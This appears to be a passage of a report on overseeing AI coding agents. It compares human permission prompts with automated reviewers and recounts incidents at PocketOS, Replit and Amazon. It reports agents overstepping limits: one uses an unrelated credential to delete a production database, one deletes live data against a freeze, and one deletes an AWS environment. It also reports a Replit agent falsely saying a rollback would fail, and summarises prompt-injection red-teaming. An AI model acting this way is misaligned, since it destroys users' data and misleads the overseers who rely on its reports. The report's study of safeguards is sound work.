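| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the reviewer, they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands (89.6%), only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. If each tester answered 30 prompts and spent five seconds on each, the testers would have spent about 44 hours in total, or roughly seven hours for each additional command stopped. Stopping each additional command would take much longer in ordinary work, because most sessions don't contain a dangerous command.

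The tester and the reviewer both missed 110 commands. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been

1,053 × (910 / 1,053) × (116 / 1,053) ≈ 100

so their errors overlapped a little more than chance would predict. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, probably because some commands were harder for anyone to recognize as dangerous. Even with independent errors, though, the testers would have added only about 16 catches. They added little mainly because they stopped so few commands in the first place.

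### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. The testers had no stake in the code, so they had less reason to be careful than developers who could lose their own work. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the test doesn't show whether people become more careful after a near miss. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, the low false-alarm rate in March makes it unlikely that indiscriminate blocking explains auto mode's result.

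If developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, or about 41%, auto mode would still catch more than twice as many as the developers. But the developers would add about 47 catches to the reviewer's, rather than six, if their errors were independent of the reviewer's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reviewer does better than routine prompts, but weak evidence that a careful person would add nothing.

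Anthropic also says that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many do so by reflex. As with the UK's change advisory boards, a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are approving by reflex, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even higher share of requests, 99.1%. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention because the correct response was always to reject them.

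Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual actions. This gap suggests that people engage more with a question about what the agent should do than with a command whose effects they have to work out. A developer who knows her company's refund policy can tell whether a plan to change it is wrong, even if she couldn't say what each command in that plan does. However, rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean catching something dangerous, since a user may simply prefer another design.

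Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction as its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, an AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But the manual sessions may have been riskier from the start, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

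Anthropic also had outside firms attack auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses, and after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it. OpenAI's results in the same test are better evidence of what a reviewer can add. Attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access, and 5.83% with Auto-review. The software developer Willison welcomed Anthropic's result but wanted more independent confirmation.

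### What independent studies found

People did much better in a small experiment with easier prompts. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

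Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert. In Anthropic's test, the dangerous command was a rare one among routine commands. Yan's participants were also judging a different kind of action. For example, most approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might want. Yan's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it suggests that people catch far more when prompts are few and easy to understand.

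Another group in Yan's experiment saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged, and blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The model had flagged all seven overreaching actions, so a person had approved each one that went ahead. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. Letting a person overrule an automated reviewer can therefore weaken the protection.

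A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. It blocked only about 40% of the overreach, yet its members felt no less in control than people in the other groups.

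Studies of working developers fit the idea of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a person 500 actions a day to review can be less safe than one that sends five. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the effects of the action clear. Incident reports can't show how often prompts prevented harm.

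*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If a tired developer approves one deletion without reading the prompt, an automated reviewer that treats past approvals as consent may then allow a worse one.

Replacing the developer's approval also removes the record that she made the decision. A team could log the agent's actions instead, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited them. Codex saves its reviewers' transcripts by default, so its users can check them after a failure.

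### When the agent and the reviewer are similar models

An automated reviewer could miss the same errors as the agent it supervises. When auto mode launched, its reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that could also run the agent. The same model could therefore choose an action and review it, and withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer wouldn't stop the model from making the same mistake in both roles.

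The March results are consistent with this concern. The reviewer missed 17% of real overreach by Claude but only 5.7% of the synthetic attempts to leak data. Another plausible explanation is that overreach is harder to recognize because the reviewer has to judge what the user meant. OpenAI's reviewer also did worse on overreach than on prompt injection, even though OpenAI's test cases for both were synthetic.

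The experiment with 1,053 testers can't settle whether agents and reviewers from the same company share blind spots, because the agent didn't choose the dangerous commands. A better test would have several companies' reviewers check real mistakes made by several companies' agents. If each reviewer missed more mistakes by its own company's agent than by other companies' agents, that would be strong evidence of shared blind spots.

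AI code review raises a similar problem. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on faulty code changes that looked plausible, and used models from the same family to classify some of the results. The paper lists this overlap as a limitation because language models can favor output that resembles their own.

Using another company's model as the reviewer might reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar data could still share some errors. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review isn't designed to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

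### Where developers still approve actions themselves

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it acknowledged that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

Some of Anthropic's customers follow similar rules. The company's article *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each command himself when he works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but approves the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages.

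These actions may be hard to undo, and the developer may know something that the reviewer doesn't, such as which database customers are using or why a colleague would misread a message. There are also few enough of them for her to examine properly. Suppose the reviewer misses 17% of overreaching actions, and her errors are independent of its errors. If she catches 60% of what it misses, only 6.8% get through. If she is tired and catches 5%, about 16% get through, which is almost as many as without her approval step.

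Claude Code allows this combination. A user can require a prompt for particular tools, even in auto mode, but has to know in advance which tools can reach production. Some of the errors that Anthropic designed auto mode to catch happen because the agent mistakes a shared system for a test copy, and a developer could make the same mistake when writing the rule.

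## What followed failures involving AI agents

In July 2025, an AI agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction to wait for approval. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the company's live data while working on what it treated as a test copy. Amazon had two incidents between these dates, and its response to the second included the largest known return to human review after failures linked to AI tools.

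### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave a routine task to a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging when its login details didn't match. It searched for other login details and found a token in an unrelated file, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). The token belonged to PocketOS's account at Railway, the company that stored its data. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the production database.

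The deletion took about nine seconds and removed three months of reservations, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes after its chief executive spoke to Crane, but by then the disruption had lasted about 30 hours.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, describes the incident from Railway's side. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Railway gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo it, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same command through its API, the interface that other software uses. Nobody at PocketOS or Railway had to approve the request.

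Crane argued that destructive actions should need a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as a reply to a text message. Within days, Railway instead made every deletion through the API reversible for 48 hours and delayed the deletion of backups too. Unlike a required text message, this delay doesn't stop customers' scripts that use the API when nobody is present.

A holding period would have worked well for PocketOS, because Crane started getting texts about failing systems almost immediately. It works less well for data that people rarely open. If an agent deletes an old archive on Friday evening, it will be gone by Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone is back at work. The delay also covers only deletions, so it wouldn't help if an agent changed every rental price to zero.

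### An instruction that nothing enforced

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it in July 2025 when the agent deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that it held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

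This approval step was only a written instruction to the model. According to SaaStr, Replit apps then used one database for both testing and live data, so an agent that could change test records could also change real ones. The agent deleted the data without asking Lemkin. It later told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this is poor evidence of why it acted, since it was wrong about the rollback.

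Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks, and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation was in beta testing.

Under the current rules in Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can read the production database but not change it. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. According to the guide, some older apps may still use one database for both development and production.

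Blocking the agent's access is a stronger safeguard than the old instruction because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The approval at publishing is weaker, since many Replit users can't read code. But a warning that a change will remove customer data is easier to understand than a command, and users see it when they have already stopped to decide whether to publish.

### A 13-hour interruption at AWS

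In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

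In a public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

These accounts mostly agree. Someone may have given a role too many permissions, and Kiro may then have used them to delete the environment. Amazon's reply didn't dispute that Kiro deleted it. The main conflict is over a second event, which the Financial Times attributed to AWS. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

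Other coverage made the December interruption sound much bigger. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours", although Amazon says storage, computing and hundreds of other services kept working.

Amazon added several safeguards, including a human approval step it called "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague approves the access itself or each change made with it. A colleague who reviews the access might notice that a role is too powerful, which is the fault Amazon identified, but an agent could then use that access for thousands of actions that nobody reviews. If a colleague had needed to approve each change, she would have seen the plan to delete the environment before Kiro carried it out.

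### The retail outages of March 2026

In Amazon's second episode, its shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One of them, on March 5, kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours.

The most detailed figures come from internal Amazon documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarized. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, was one of the triggers of that outage, which caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The March 5 outage followed a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. It led to 6.3 million lost orders.

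Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, then announced "temporary safety practices" that would introduce "controlled friction". For 90 days, engineers would need two people to review each change to about 335 of the most important retail systems. They would also have to use an internal documentation and approval tool, and an automated system would check changes against Amazon's reliability rules.

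The Financial Times reported a different rule, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg for *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026). In a correction on its website, Amazon also denied introducing "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools".

| What the press reported | What Amazon said | Whether both can be true |
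|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a trend of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code | Yes, because Amazon's statement covers about a week of outages and the reported trend covers months |
| Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues | They don't have to | No |
| Two people must review each change to about 335 systems for 90 days | There are no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools | Only if Amazon meant requirements specific to AI |

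The 90-day rule applied to changes in important systems, whether or not engineers used AI to make them. Engineers who used AI on those systems would still face a new requirement, so Amazon's denial is misleading if read as covering the whole reset. Amazon's correction doesn't mention the reset, but the evidence for it is fairly good because several outlets described the internal documents and quoted a named executive.

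The evidence for the senior-approval rule is weaker. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the additional senior reviews as fact, although Amazon disputes them. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a narrower version of Amazon's denial, that such approval isn't required for every AI-assisted change, so some changes could still require it.

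The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. The published reports don't show whether the deletion was meant to correct a mistake or avoid embarrassment.

### What a second reviewer could have caught

Amazon says that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was probably the March 2 outage. A second or third engineer who relied on the same wiki could have approved the same mistake, as happened at Citibank. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed current information from another source, such as a test or the team that ran the system.

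In the March 5 outage, as in Swedbank's, staff bypassed an existing process. Requiring two reviewers instead of one does nothing if an engineer can deploy a change without any review. The requirement to use the approval tool was therefore probably more important than the second reviewer, as long as the system rejected changes that hadn't gone through the tool.

The reviews may still have been worth the time on systems this important. If each of the 335 systems changed five times a day and each review took 15 minutes, two reviews per change would take about 840 hours a day, or five hours each for 168 people. If Amazon already required one review, the reset would have added half of that. A company with thousands of software engineers could keep this up for three months, but it has reason to look for a method that takes less time afterward.

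Treadwell announced that while the temporary rules applied, Amazon would invest in "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning programs that follow fixed rules and AI agents that check other work. Amazon thus presented the human reviews from the start as a way to gain time to build automated safeguards.

### When the 90 days ended

The 90 days would have ended around early June 2026. Neither Amazon nor the press appears to have reported whether the company dropped the two-person reviews, extended them, or kept them for fewer systems. The case shows that a large company was willing to slow down its engineers, at least temporarily.

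The expiry date at least meant someone had to decide, unlike Barings' open-ended exemption from its exposure limit. But an expiry date can also end useful reviews by default, if their automated replacement is late and nobody remembers to renew them.

By October, Amazon's senior engineers were encouraging more use of AI. Terkowitz (2026) published a memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* telling engineers who hadn't yet applied AI to their daily work to do so as soon as possible. The memo acknowledged that Amazon had sometimes judged AI use by counting tokens (the units of text that models process), code changes and reviews, and called these measures deeply flawed.

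Counting reviews can weaken a two-person rule. If managers reward engineers for the number of reviews they complete, an engineer gains more by approving ten changes quickly than by finding the fault in one. The memo warned that using such measures as targets could do harm, but also said they correlate well with results that matter.

### Whether access rights were the real cause

Amazon argued that the AWS interruption could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. There is a good case that the same is true of the PocketOS and Replit deletions. PocketOS's token could delete production data although the task only concerned staging, and Lemkin's Replit agent could write to the only copy of the database in use. Narrower permissions would have prevented both deletions, whether a person, a script or an AI model sent the command. An ordinary coding mistake in Cloudflare's cleanup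 program caused similar damage.

Access rights determine what damage is possible, but not how often a person or agent makes a destructive mistake. Suppose a developer and an agent have the same excessive access, and each makes such a mistake once in 100,000 actions. A developer who takes 10 actions a day would make one about every 27 years, while an agent that takes 500 would make one every 200 days. Excessive access can therefore cause damage regularly once an agent has it, even if the agent is no more careless than the developer.

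When its login failed during a test, the PocketOS agent searched unrelated files for another credential and deleted a volume. An engineer would probably have asked for help. Abdelwahab acknowledges that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something else. At Replit, the agent acted against a direct instruction. AI contributed to both failures, although better access controls would have contained the damage.

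The argument is stronger for Amazon's retail outages. An outdated wiki can mislead an engineer who isn't using AI, and Amazon says AI played no part in the other incidents it reviewed that week. Wharton instead blames language models' inability to reason about cause and effect. That doesn't explain why a person acted on the advice, or why a single error could affect so much of the site. Amazon said its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

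It isn't publicly known whether an engineer with the same role would have deleted the environment in the AWS interruption. The companies' explanations also deserve some caution. Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits from calling the failure a user error. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", though he admitted that the API had lacked the delay.

Limiting access is a sensible first step on either view, but it can't remove every risk, because an agent needs some access to be useful. An agent that updates prices can also set the wrong ones. Human approval is more useful for actions the agent needs to perform than for those it should never have access to.

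### How long the safeguards have lasted

"Restored for fewer cases" again includes new approvals.

| Failure | Response | Outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No agent changes to production databases | Replaced by an automated check | Still in the current rules |
| | User's approval of database changes when publishing | Restored for fewer cases | In the current rules, start date unclear |
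| AWS, December 2025 | Peer review for production access | Restored for fewer cases | No end date announced |
| Amazon retail, March 2026 | Two reviewers for changes to about 335 systems | Restored for fewer cases | Planned for 90 days, later status unknown |
| | Automated checks against reliability rules | Replaced by an automated check | Part of the 90-day reset, with lasting automated safeguards planned |
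| PocketOS, April 2026 | 48-hour delay on deletions through Railway's API | Replaced by a holding period | No end date announced |

The only human approval with a planned end probably also needed the most reviewers. Users can approve database changes quickly when they publish, and they have to be there to publish anyway. This fits the view that approvals last longer when they cover few actions, but four well-known failures are too few to establish it. Amazon's quick return to two-person reviews also fits the cycle view, under which exemptions or removal should follow, though nobody has yet documented either.

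Elsewhere, companies have continued to replace routine approvals, as Anthropic did when it made an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code four months after the PocketOS deletion. Human approval still seems common for the riskiest actions. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) describes a theCUBE Research survey of 25 technology and security leaders. Of the 19 whose organizations had agents in production, none let the agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. With so few respondents, the true share that allow this could be as high as about 15%, even if the sample were random.

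The survey also records what leaders believe their agents are allowed to do, which can differ from what the agents can do. Crane had written explicit safety rules for his agent and thought his company was protected, and Lemkin's agent was supposed to wait for approval. An organization can look for such gaps by giving an agent a harmless copy of its systems and checking which destructive actions the agent can complete alone. Only four of the 25 leaders said they had tested any scenario in which an AI system or agent caused an incident.
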